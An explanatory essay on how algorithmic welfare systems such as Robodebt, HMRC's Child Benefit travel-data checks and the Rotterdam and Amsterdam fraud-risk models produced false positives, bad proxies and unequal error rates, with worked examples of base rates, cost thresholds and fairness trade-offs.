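# What failures of algorithmic welfare systems reveal about AI that optimizes human behaviour

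## How welfare algorithms turn data into payments and penalties

A welfare algorithm is software that helps decide who receives, keeps, repays or loses a public benefit. Some welfare algorithms apply fixed rules that officials wrote, and others score people according to patterns in past cases. Governments use them largely because there are too many claims for staff to examine each one. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that the department pays around 24.3 million people and overpaid £9.9 billion, or 3.2% of its spending, in the year to March 2026.

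Many of these systems are also meant to change what people do, for instance to make them look for work or report new income promptly. They share that purpose with steering systems, which are AI systems that choose messages, rewards or penalties to influence behaviour.

Welfare software does three fairly distinct jobs: checking entitlement, choosing which recipients and applicants to investigate, and enforcing the conditions of support. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* examines an example of the first, Peru's household targeting system, SISFOH. The system uses administrative records to classify how poor a household is, which helps determine whether the household qualifies for support.

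Conditionality means making a benefit depend on behaviour. For example, PBS News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over timing of new work requirements* (2026) describes a new rule for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. In states that expanded the programme to more adults, the rule requires people to work or volunteer 80 hours a month, or attend school at least half-time. A sanction suspends, reduces or cancels a benefit because someone did not meet a condition. Sanctions vary greatly in severity. According to McVicar's review, *The impact of monitoring and sanctioning on unemployment exit and job-finding rates*, Portugal cancels unemployment benefit when someone refuses a suitable job offer, while Sweden suspends it for a week. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations enforces its conditions through software called the Targeted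 Compliance Framework, parts of which it paused in 2025 amid reviews of their legality.

### From a flight record to a stopped payment

A recent British case shows every step from data to payment. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must generally live in the United Kingdom to qualify. HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so a parent who emigrates without telling it can keep receiving money for years. In August 2025, after a pilot the year before, HMRC began using travel data to find such parents. The account below comes mostly from the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

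One of the people it caught was a mother whom the travel data showed on board a flight. She had never checked in and was in hospital with sepsis at the time, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*.

The error began with the records held by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Airlines collect these passenger details before departure, so they include people who booked but stayed at home. The Home Office does not collect border control data from people leaving the country. Under a fixed rule, it matched the passenger records against Child Benefit claims and reported to HMRC anyone who appeared to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more.

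In the pilot, experienced officers then looked up each match in the payroll tax system and dropped people who still had a job in the UK. Those officers were not available when HMRC scaled up, so it used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC told the auditors that it automated none of the decisions to open enquiries, suspend payments or end eligibility.

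HMRC stopped payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. At 2026-27 rates, a family with two children loses £44.95 for each week of suspension. HMRC's letter gave claimants a month to prove UK residence with bank statements, a school letter, a summary from the family doctor and return tickets. A person who never travelled would struggle to produce the tickets. Claimants with flights to the European Economic Area received a 14-page form with more than 70 questions.

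HMRC treated claimants' responses, including silence, as data. It ended the payments of people who did not reply, as it did for people who had emigrated. In the pilot, HMRC judged 61% of the claimants it opened enquiries on to be ineligible, and it took this high share as support for a design that suspended payments at once. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most other British benefits, also draws conclusions from missing responses when it estimates fraud. The DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) explains that if a claimant does not supply the evidence a reviewer requests, the department ends the claim and assumes fraud, although it looks at such cases again after four months.

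HMRC suspended 23,794 payments in this first rollout. By April 2026 it had found 38% of the claimants ineligible and had confirmed or cleared 59% (14,156 families). It settled most of the eligible cases by mid-November, but about 7% of them were still waiting at the end of December. A person was involved at every decision point, but this did little good because HMRC didn't check payroll records, the one source that could have cleared many of the families, until the end. HMRC has since restored the payroll check and now gives claimants a month to reply before suspending payments.

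### Fixed rules and learned predictions

The Child Benefit system used rule-based automation, with no machine learning. An official can state its 12-week rule in one sentence, and the rule always gives the same result for the same travel record. Some of the best-known failures in welfare also involved rule-based systems, including the Targeted Compliance Framework and Robodebt, an Australian scheme for reclaiming supposed overpayments.

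A predictive model learns its rule from data instead of having a person write it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one to screen requests for advances, which are loans that support people until their first payment of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a classifier, trained on the characteristics and outcomes of past claims, that estimates the probability of fraud in each new request. Requests above a threshold go to an employee, who approves or refuses them, as Counsel's *Good decision making* also describes. The department retrains the model if its performance drops or if an assessment finds disparities between groups. In July 2025 this was DWP's only machine learning model in use at scale. That October, the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025)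 counted four more in development and testing.

The model learns what counts as fraud from staff decisions. In the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* fairness assessment (2025), a referral counts as correct when an employee refuses the payment. If employees tend to refuse a certain kind of honest applicant, those refusals can enter the training data as fraud. As a precaution, the department mixes randomly chosen requests in with the high-risk ones and does not tell the employee the score or that a model made the referral. HMRC's officers, by contrast, knew why each case had reached them.

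A learned model can pick up past mistakes without anyone intending it, and its errors are harder to trace to a line of text than those of a rule-based system. Amsterdam's Smart Check, a predictive model for welfare applications, is a learned model. The rule-based failures are still relevant to AI, because the problem in the Child Benefit case did not depend on how the software arrived at its rule. HMRC acted on a proxy target, a measurable quantity that a system uses in place of the outcome that matters. It used flight records as a proxy for where families lived. The gap between the two was small for any one traveller but large across thousands of claims, and a learned model that acts on a poor proxy will have the same problem.

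### False alarms, missed cases and base rates

A false positive is a person a system flags or penalizes even though they did nothing wrong, like the mother in hospital. A false negative is a person it misses even though they broke a rule or were overpaid, such as a parent who kept claiming after moving to France but never appeared in the flight data because they took a ferry. Lowering a predictive model's threshold for flagging people catches more fraud but also flags more honest people, and raising it does the reverse.

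How many flags are wrong also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the problem being looked for is present. The base rate for Universal Credit overpayments is high. DWP's reviewers found that 21 in 100 claims were overpaid in the year to March 2026, through fraud or mistakes by claimants or officials. The base rate for undeclared emigration is much lower, and the HMRC pilot allows a rough calculation because it started from a random sample of 200,000 claimants. HMRC investigated 4,183 matches and found 2,245 people ineligible, about 1.1% of the sample. The other 1,938, who were eligible or had a UK job on record, make up about 1% of all eligible claimants in the sample.

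Although the rule wrongly picked out only one honest person in a hundred, 46% of its matches were false positives, because only about one person in a hundred was ineligible to begin with. The rule was still useful, since a match was nearly fifty times as likely to be ineligible as a claimant drawn at random. An agency that reports only one of these figures gives a misleading picture.

The same caution applies to DWP's statement that its advances model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. If, say, 5 in 100 requests were fraudulent, a model three times better than chance would be right about 15 of every 100 people it flagged and wrong about 85. The harm to those 85 depends on what happens during the check. For flagged requests that an employee goes on to approve, the median extra delay is one day, whereas HMRC's false positives could lose weeks of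 income. (The one-day figure leaves out honest people whom the employee refuses.)

False negatives are harder to count, because an agency that doesn't check some claimants at random learns only about the people it already suspects. HMRC's pilot did not investigate the roughly 195,700 claimants whom the rule passed over, so it can't show how many of them had left the country. DWP got its figure of 21 in 100 by picking 3,998 Universal Credit claims at random and having trained staff review them.

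### Three ways a measured behaviour can improve

Errors of this kind concern what a person has already done. Conditionality adds another difficulty because people can change their behaviour in response to the measurement. Suppose an employment agency requires 100 claimants to log ten job applications each a month. (*Job search monitoring and assistance for the unemployed* gives a similar standard of about two employers a week, as in Maryland or Switzerland.) At first, 60 claimants meet the requirement. Some months after the agency begins to threaten sanctions, 80 do. There are at least three possible explanations for the increase.

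| What happened | People still on the benefit | People who log ten applications | Measured compliance | People who apply for more jobs than before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 60% | – |
| 20 people start applying | 100 | 80 | 80% | 20 |
| 25 people who fell short leave the benefit | 75 | 60 | 80% | 0 |
| 20 people log applications they never made | 100 | 80 | 80% | 0 |

The measured compliance rate is the share of people still counted who either comply or falsely report that they do. It can rise because more people comply, because more people report falsely, or because people leave the count, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which happened. A rise will usually reflect a mix of all three.

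McVicar reviewed seven studies that isolate the effect of monitoring job search, and four found clear increases in the rate at which people left unemployment or entered work. In one, the chance of finding a job within eight months rose by 23%.

An agency that tracks only its unemployment rolls would count people who leave as successes, even if they moved to another benefit instead of finding work. *The consequences of job search monitoring for the long-term unemployed* (De Brouwer, Leduc and Tojerow, 2023) found that monitoring moved people from unemployment benefit onto disability insurance and had no effect on moves into employment. *The Long-term Effects of Job Search Requirements* (Petrongolo, 2009) studied a British reform that tightened the search rules. People who became unemployed soon after the reform were 2.5 to 3% more likely to move onto incapacity benefit than those who became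 unemployed six months earlier, and 4 to 5% less likely to have any earnings in the following year.

Something similar may be happening in the United States. Nebraska introduced the Medicaid work requirement before other states, and people there are reportedly losing coverage over paperwork (Galewitz, 2026, *It’s the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*). The federal government has since allowed states to delay terminations until the end of June 2027 while they test their eligibility systems (Landi, 2026, *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*).

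Reports can change while the behaviour they are meant to measure stays the same, and lying is only the most obvious way this happens. A claimant might replace ten calls to former colleagues with ten formal applications, which improves the log without increasing the amount of searching. *Structural empirical evaluation of job search monitoring* (2015), which uses a randomized Dutch experiment, finds some shift of this kind towards formal channels, though the prospect of moving to a better job later makes it smaller. The agency can also change the figures itself. DWP recently stopped counting assumed fraud in cases where a Universal Credit claimant later provided the missing evidence, which cut its fraud estimate for the year to March 2025 by £130 million without any change in claimants' behaviour.

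An agency must do two things to tell the three apart: follow the people who leave, for example through earnings records, and check behaviour without relying on people's own reports. Clinicians who use contingency management, a treatment that promptly rewards verified behaviour, check with urine drug tests. These tests guard against false reports but provide no information about patients who stop coming.

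## When the measured quantity is not the one that matters

A urine test measures something close to what a clinic cares about, but welfare agencies often have to rely on measures much further from what they need to know. The best-documented example is Robodebt, which ran in Australia from July 2015 to November 2019. To know whether it had overpaid someone, the government needed that person's income in each fortnight on benefits, but the tax office data it had showed their pay for the year.

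### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

From July 2010, Australian law applied the income test for benefits fortnight by fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings every two weeks to Centrelink, the benefits service of the Department of Human Services. The tax office held the annual pay that employers had declared for each worker. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Murphy (2021) described how Robodebt's software spread this declared pay evenly over the fortnights of the period under review and compared the average with what the person had reported. Where the average was higher, the department suspected an overpayment.

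Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half. In each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, this person earns nothing and truthfully reports zero income. But their annual pay of A$13,000, averaged over 26 fortnights, is A$500 a fortnight, so all 13 reports look false.

The size of the debt depends on the benefit's rules. In a simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. An income of A$500 would reduce it by A$200, making the apparent overpayment A$2,600 over 13 fortnights. The table compares this person with three others who also earned A$13,000 in the year and claimed benefits in the second half.

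| Work during the year | Actual pay per fortnight on benefits | Reported pay per fortnight | True overpayment | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked only before claiming | A$0 | A$0 | A$0 | A$2,600 |
| Steady job all year, reported | A$500 | A$500 | A$0 | A$0 |
| Steady job all year, hidden | A$500 | A$0 | A$2,600 | A$2,600 |
| Worked only while claiming, hidden | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$5,850 | A$2,600 |

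Averaging gives the right answer for the two people with steady jobs. It produces a false debt for the person who stopped work before claiming. For the person who worked only while claiming, it calculates less than half of the actual debt. The three people who reported nothing have the same annual pay and the same Centrelink reports, so the department could not have told them apart with a better calculation. It needed other evidence, such as payslips.

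A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces long passages of its findings. According to these, the department often averaged income over the employment dates the employer had given, not over the whole year. With accurate dates, the person in the example would have had no debt. But the dates did not always match the period worked, and even with accurate dates, averaging could still misstate the income of someone whose shifts varied from week to week.

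Most people's pay did vary. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation, summarizes an analysis its author did for the royal commission, which covered benefit recipients who had some income. Income was stable over the tax year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, around 5% of unemployed people and adult students, and between 5% and 10% of parents. Among people with variable income, more than 80% had periods when they earned over A$200 a fortnight more or less than their average. Governments had encouraged this pattern by amending social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to get recipients to take part-time and casual work. The people who did so had the uneven earnings that averaging misrepresented.

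### The reversed burden of proof

A discrepancy between two records can be a good reason to ask someone a question, and the department used it roughly that way before Robodebt. Compliance officers examined the person's file and could require information from employers. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the figure was about right. Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from the tax record alone, without confirmation from the employer or the recipient.

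The department sent the person a letter with a deadline for confirming or correcting the tax office's information. If the person sent nothing, or too little to explain the discrepancy, the department assumed that they had earned the average in every fortnight and sent a second letter demanding repayment. HMRC later also counted silence against people in its Child Benefit checks. Those who did respond to the department had to find payslips and bank statements up to five years old, although nobody had warned them at the time to keep any. The department had the power to demand these documents itself, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes.

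The department could also add a 10% penalty, which it called a recovery fee. For the person in the example, this would add A$260 to a debt that did not exist. To charge the penalty, the department had to find that the recipient had broken the law by failing to report a change in income. According to the commission, the department's internal legal advice seems to have rested on the assumption that this had happened whenever averaging produced a debt. The department thus used the same average as proof of both debt and misconduct.

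People still on benefits had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department began automatic deductions from their payments. It could take tax refunds from people who had left the system, mostly through software-generated notices, and it also used private debt collectors.

### Warnings and rulings

The department had evidence of the problem from its own pilot. The commission concluded that if the full scheme had similar results, 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging.

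Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, had advised against the method in 2014. SBS reported from the commission's hearings that an internal review found no evidence that the department passed this advice to Human Services before the scheme began. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not explicitly mention averaging, and it said that the way the government assessed income would not change.

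Some recipients appealed and won. By 30 May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions. The government kept averaging and did not appeal to a court, which could have settled the question for everyone. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended, among other things, a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to the attention of senior officials and a public platform for such rulings.

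In January 2017 a Centrelink employee told a journalist about incorrect debts. According to a summary of the employee's complaints, there were errors beyond averaging, such as counting the same income twice after misidentifying an employer, and Centrelink did not let officers check the automated result against evidence the person had already provided. The minister, Alan Tudge, dictated a reply to the journalist less than 15 minutes after hearing of the allegations, and the reply did not address incorrect debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry the same year. The commission found that both departments acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office.

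The scheme ended after two people challenged their debts in court. Madeleine Masterton was the first, and in March 2019 a government solicitor advised the department that its method was probably unlawful. The department dropped her debt, which avoided a ruling, and kept the scheme going for months, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). Deanna Amato then brought a test case. She had worked full-time for half a tax year before claiming a student benefit, much like the person in the example. On 27 November 2019 the government accepted a court declaration that her debt was invalid.

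By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures count unlawful debts, which are not quite the same as false positives, because some of the 433,000 had probably been overpaid. Averaging could not establish which ones.

### Settlements and investigations up to 2026

The government withdrew the debts and promised refunds. In 2021 Murphy approved a class action settlement of another A$112 million. The judge thought that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. He remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

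The royal commission was more critical two years later, after hearing 115 witnesses. It reported "dishonesty and collusion" to hide Robodebt's lack of a legal basis, and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also knew of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed they owed money.

The class action's lawyers appealed the 2021 settlement in September 2024. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement that adds A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. About 125,000 people registered. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the government's total cost at more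 than A$2.4 billion, well above the sum it had claimed from recipients.

The commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. The NACC reversed that decision in 2025 and published its findings on 11 March 2026 (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The NACC found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015, during work on the cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It made no corruption finding against the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison. It referred neither official to prosecutors because key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal trial.

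The officials' deception explains much of why Robodebt lasted four years, but automation also contributed to the harm. Officers had averaged incomes before 2015 without comparable harm, because they usually looked at the file and often asked the recipient. Automation removed those checks and let the department act on far more cases. It had previously reviewed around 20,000 files for each tax year, and it now targeted 866,857 possible overpayments from three years.

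### Rotterdam's learned proxy

Robodebt's proxy was simple enough to check with a calculator, but a predictive model builds its proxy from many small associations that outsiders rarely get to see. Rotterdam is an exception. The Dutch city pays welfare to about 30,000 people, and from 2017 to 2021 it used a model, originally built by the consultancy Accenture, to help choose whom to investigate. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the code, the trained model and the training data, which the city had accidentally left inside a file of charts.

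*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes the model as a set of 500 decision trees. Each tree used the answers to up to nine questions about a person, such as whether the person was a woman, to assign a number. Each new tree corrected some of the earlier trees' errors, and the combined numbers gave a risk score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Investigators checked some people's bank statements and visited others at home, where they reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

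The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood and the length of a person's last relationship. About 20 concerned language. Another 54 recorded caseworkers' subjective judgements, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). One of these came from a box for general comments, which the city converted to 1 if it contained any text and 0 if it was empty. A note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note saying the opposite. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes would be used to calculate a risk score.

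A deeper problem was the labels, the answers attached to past cases that the model learns to predict. Rotterdam labelled each of 12,707 people it had already investigated as fraud or no fraud. The fraud label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. Rotterdam says many violations occur because recipients must immediately report small changes in income or living situation, through a process that many of them do not understand. A model could therefore predict the label quite well by finding people who struggle with forms. Speaking poor Dutch might then predict the label even if it had no relation to dishonesty.

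The labels also depended on whom the city had chosen to investigate. Some people were in the data because of a random draw, others because of an anonymous tip or a themed check, such as one on all the men in a certain postcode. About half the people in the training data had a fraud label, but random checks found violations among only 21% of recipients. The data included 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample would have included about 880. Age was nevertheless the most important input, and being young raised the score.

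The resulting model was weak. The city's own evaluation found it 50% more accurate than random selection. If that holds for the people it flagged, about 32 in every 100 would have broken a rule, compared with 21 in 100 picked at random, and the other 68 would be false positives. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, examined the model's performance curve and called it "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the city's figure is right, but the gain is small for a system that used hundreds of facts about each person and could lead to investigators entering their homes.

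To see what the model responded to, Braun and colleagues used it to score copies of the training data that differed in only one trait. When everyone was recorded as speaking poor Dutch, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when everyone was recorded as speaking good Dutch. Recording everyone as a woman instead of a man raised the number flagged by a quarter. When they changed several traits at once, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

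These tests show that the model used language and gender, but not whether it was wrong more often about migrants or women than about other people. The journalists needed the labels to check that, and the city withheld them on privacy grounds. Some of the altered records may also describe very unusual people, such as a parent over 60 with a young child. Rotterdam accepted the findings overall and said it had reached similar conclusions from its own tests. The city had changed the inputs four times without removing the bias, and it suspended the model in 2021. It now regards the language inputs as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

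### Three gaps, and Goodhart's law

Robodebt had a measurement gap. The law was clear that income in each fortnight mattered, but the department measured it badly. Better data can close such a gap, and for most people payslips would have been enough. South Africa's income check for a relief grant has a similar gap because it treats money arriving in a bank account as income.

Rotterdam's model had a label gap because it learned to predict the outcomes of past investigations, but the city wanted to find fraud. More data of the same sort would only have made the model better at predicting the wrong thing. The city would have had to change the label, for instance by asking investigators to record mistakes and deliberate fraud separately. Even then, someone has to decide what the label should capture. For its Smart Check model, Amsterdam chose whether an application was "investigation worthy".

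A proxy can also start out accurate and become less accurate over time. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it as a means of control. In the earlier example, an agency wants claimants to log ten job applications a month. Before it threatens sanctions, the claimants who log ten may find work sooner because they are the keenest to work. Afterwards, less keen claimants log ten as well, so the number no longer separates the two groups. A clinic that rewards attendance instead of abstinence runs a similar risk.

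Robodebt's average was wrong from the first day and did not decay through manipulation, because recipients could not change what an employer had told the tax office years before. People scored in Rotterdam had little chance to manipulate the measure either, since most did not know what raised their score. If caseworkers had learned how the comment box affected scores, some might have filled it in or left it blank to protect a client, and the input would have lost whatever meaning it had. Secrecy can slow this decay, but it also makes errors like the comment box harder to notice.

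Goodhart's law better describes what happened among Robodebt's managers. The commission found that they measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount of money saved. A false debt adds to recorded savings just as a real one does, at least until someone overturns it. The managers were best placed to fix the income averaging, but their target rewarded them for leaving it in place. In 2016 senior managers pressed staff hard for results. The minister received briefings on unprecedented numbers of reviews and large savings, but these left out the staff's concerns about errors.

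### When a proxy is tolerable

Every agency needs proxies because none can watch people earn money. Even a payslip is a proxy, though a more reliable one than an annual total. The department would have needed more than 40 years to work through Robodebt's first 866,857 discrepancies at around 20,000 files a year. An agency that gives up data matching and risk scores still has to choose whom to check, and it may fall back on neighbours' tips and staff hunches, whose error rates nobody has measured. Delay also hurts recipients. Rotterdam argued that it aimed to find changes in people's circumstances quickly because the longer an overpayment runs, the worse the outcome for the person who has to repay it.

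This is a good defence of using a proxy to decide whom to ask, but a much weaker one of using it to decide what people owe. Robodebt's planners appear to have reasoned that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies must include many debts. The commission pointed out that a discrepancy need not mean an overpayment, and that the files officers had already reviewed probably contained most of the money. Evidence before the commission also suggested that welfare fraud was minuscule, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

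The 2021 court declaration covers only debts for which the government relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person's earnings were steady. For someone on a constant wage, the average is a good proxy, and an employment contract or a few payslips could show that the wage was constant.

A proxy is tolerable when its error is known and small, and when the agency checks it against evidence about the individual before anyone is harmed. To measure the error, the agency has to test the proxy on a random sample of cases and establish the true answer for each one some other way. It helps if others can repeat the test. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments document the assumptions and data behind such measures, and that the government make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

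The acceptable error in a proxy depends on the consequences. A proxy that leads to a phone call can be wrong far more often than one that leads to a debt. People must also be able to complete the check on individual evidence, and the agency should do most of the work where it has the power to obtain the records. Robodebt failed on all of these points. Rotterdam did better because it investigated people before cutting their benefits, but the investigation could itself be seriously intrusive, and by the rough estimate above, about two-thirds of the people it flagged had broken no rule.

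An overall error rate can also hide large differences between groups. Rotterdam's training data included only 52 people under 27, so even if its model had been much more accurate overall, the city would still have known very little about how often the model was wrong about young people.

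## Who pays for the errors

When an agency moves its threshold for flagging people, it shifts losses from one party to another. False positives mostly harm the people flagged, who may wait for money, hunt for documents or have an investigator at the door, while false negatives mostly harm the agency. An official who sets the threshold is therefore deciding whose losses count more, even if the choice looks technical.

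### The price behind a threshold

A short formula makes the trade explicit. Let p be the probability that a claim is wrong. L_FP is the loss if the agency acts on a correct claim, L_FN is the loss if it leaves a wrong claim alone, and a right decision costs nothing. If the agency acts, its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_FP. If it does nothing, its expected loss is p × L_FN. Acting is the better choice when (1 − p) × L_FP is smaller than p × L_FN, which rearranges to:

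p > L_FP / (L_FP + L_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the agency should act when it is more than 50% sure. If a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative, the agency should be more than 90% sure before acting.

The British model for Universal Credit advances gives a realistic figure for the loss from paying a wrong request. DWP told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff refused. That is at most about £715 per refusal. If paying a wrong request costs the department £700 and a check takes £35 of staff time (an invented figure), a needless check costs the department £35 and a missed case costs it £665, because it loses £700 but saves the £35 check. The table uses these numbers and adds invented losses for claimants.

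| Losses counted | L_FP | L_FN | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's only | £35 | £665 | 5% |
| Plus £100 for an honest claimant's short delay | £135 | £665 | 17% |
| Plus £1,000, instead of £100, for a long suspension | £1,035 | £665 | 61% |
| The long suspension, plus £300 for an overpaid claimant who later falls into debt | £1,035 | £965 | 52% |

If the department counted only its own losses, it would check people who are 95% likely to be honest. If it also counts the harm of a long suspension, it should not check anyone who is more likely to be honest than not. The last row shows that counting claimants' losses can also lower the threshold for a check, because an unnoticed overpayment can become a debt.

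An agency can also reduce the harm its false positives do. DWP used to put claims flagged by its software on hold while officials investigated them. *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that DWP stopped doing this routinely after claimants and politicians complained. This moves DWP from the third row of the table to the second, and makes a much lower threshold defensible with the same model.

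Some losses are hard to value in money. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman whose claim DWP reviewed repeatedly over two years, although it knew that distress over one review had led her to attempt suicide. An independent examiner awarded her £250 for wrong advice and later recommended £100 because DWP had ignored her requests for support. Nothing in the article suggests that a model picked her claim, and she was not clearly a false positive, since the first review ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. But her case shows a simplification in the formula, which treats a check as harmless whenever the claim turns out to be wrong.

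### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam made an unusually serious effort to limit claimants' losses. It began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal became public. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. It gave journalists the code, several versions of the model and aggregate results. Most of what follows comes from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

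Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and in some cases visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. If it flagged an application, one enforcement employee would check whether the flag made sense, a second would investigate and someone in another department would decide, according to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*.

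The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from its inputs so that staff can see what raised a score. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

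The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's staff flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

This mismatch changes what the threshold means. If 0.56 were a true probability, the formula would imply that the city considered a needless investigation about 1.3 times as bad as a missed case (0.56 divided by 0.44). But the model was trained on data in which bad applications were common. If we assume, as a rough correction, that half the training cases and 7% of real applications deserved investigation, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real probability of about 9%. A 9% threshold makes sense only if a missed case is about ten times as bad as a needless investigation, and a city that wanted fewer investigations probably did not intend that.

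The city first tested the model in May 2022 on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The model had no access to anyone's nationality or gender, so these differences presumably arose because some of its 15 inputs were correlated with them.

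### Four measures of the same errors

"Wrongly flag" can mean several things, and the definition chosen affects who appears to be treated unfairly. Lighthouse Reports published error rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the original model. The table shows these rates as numbers of people per 1,000 applicants in each group.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved investigation | 597 | 470 |
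| Rightly flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Missed | 243 | 261 |
| Share of the group flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, out of everyone) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, out of those who did not deserve it) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged, out of everyone flagged) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model's false positive rate, which would matter most to an applicant who has done nothing wrong, was much higher for non-Dutch applicants. But its flags were more often wrong when the applicant was Dutch, so an investigator reviewing flagged files would notice a higher false discovery rate for that group.

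Amsterdam chose to equalize the false positive share, reasoning that a needless investigation is a burden that every group should bear equally. The city rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure gave too much weight to the model's efficiency. This was a considered choice about whose losses count, but a weakness of the false positive share is that it depends on how many blameless people a group contains. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones.

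All these measures also assume the experts' verdicts were correct. If experts were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some of the 354 "rightly flagged" people were false positives, and the real gap was wider than the table shows.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The measures conflict because the two groups have different base rates. In the sample behind these figures, about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants deserved investigation. Write p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate, FDR for the false discovery rate and TPR for the share of true cases that the model catches. Then in any group:

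FPR = TPR × p / (1 − p) × FDR / (1 − FDR)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out this relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). It follows because wrongly flagged people make up (1 − p) × FPR of the group, rightly flagged people make up p × TPR, and the ratio of the first share to the second is FDR / (1 − FDR).

If a model catches the same share of true cases in both groups and has the same false discovery rate in both, the only term that can differ is p / (1 − p), which is 1.48 for the non-Dutch group and 0.89 for the Dutch group. The false positive rate must then be about 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants, however carefully the model is built.

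Under the theorem, if two groups have different base rates, and a model flags some people correctly and others wrongly, then its false positive rate, its false discovery rate and the share of true cases it misses cannot all be the same in both groups. The conflict does not arise if the model never flags a blameless person, as with a perfect model.

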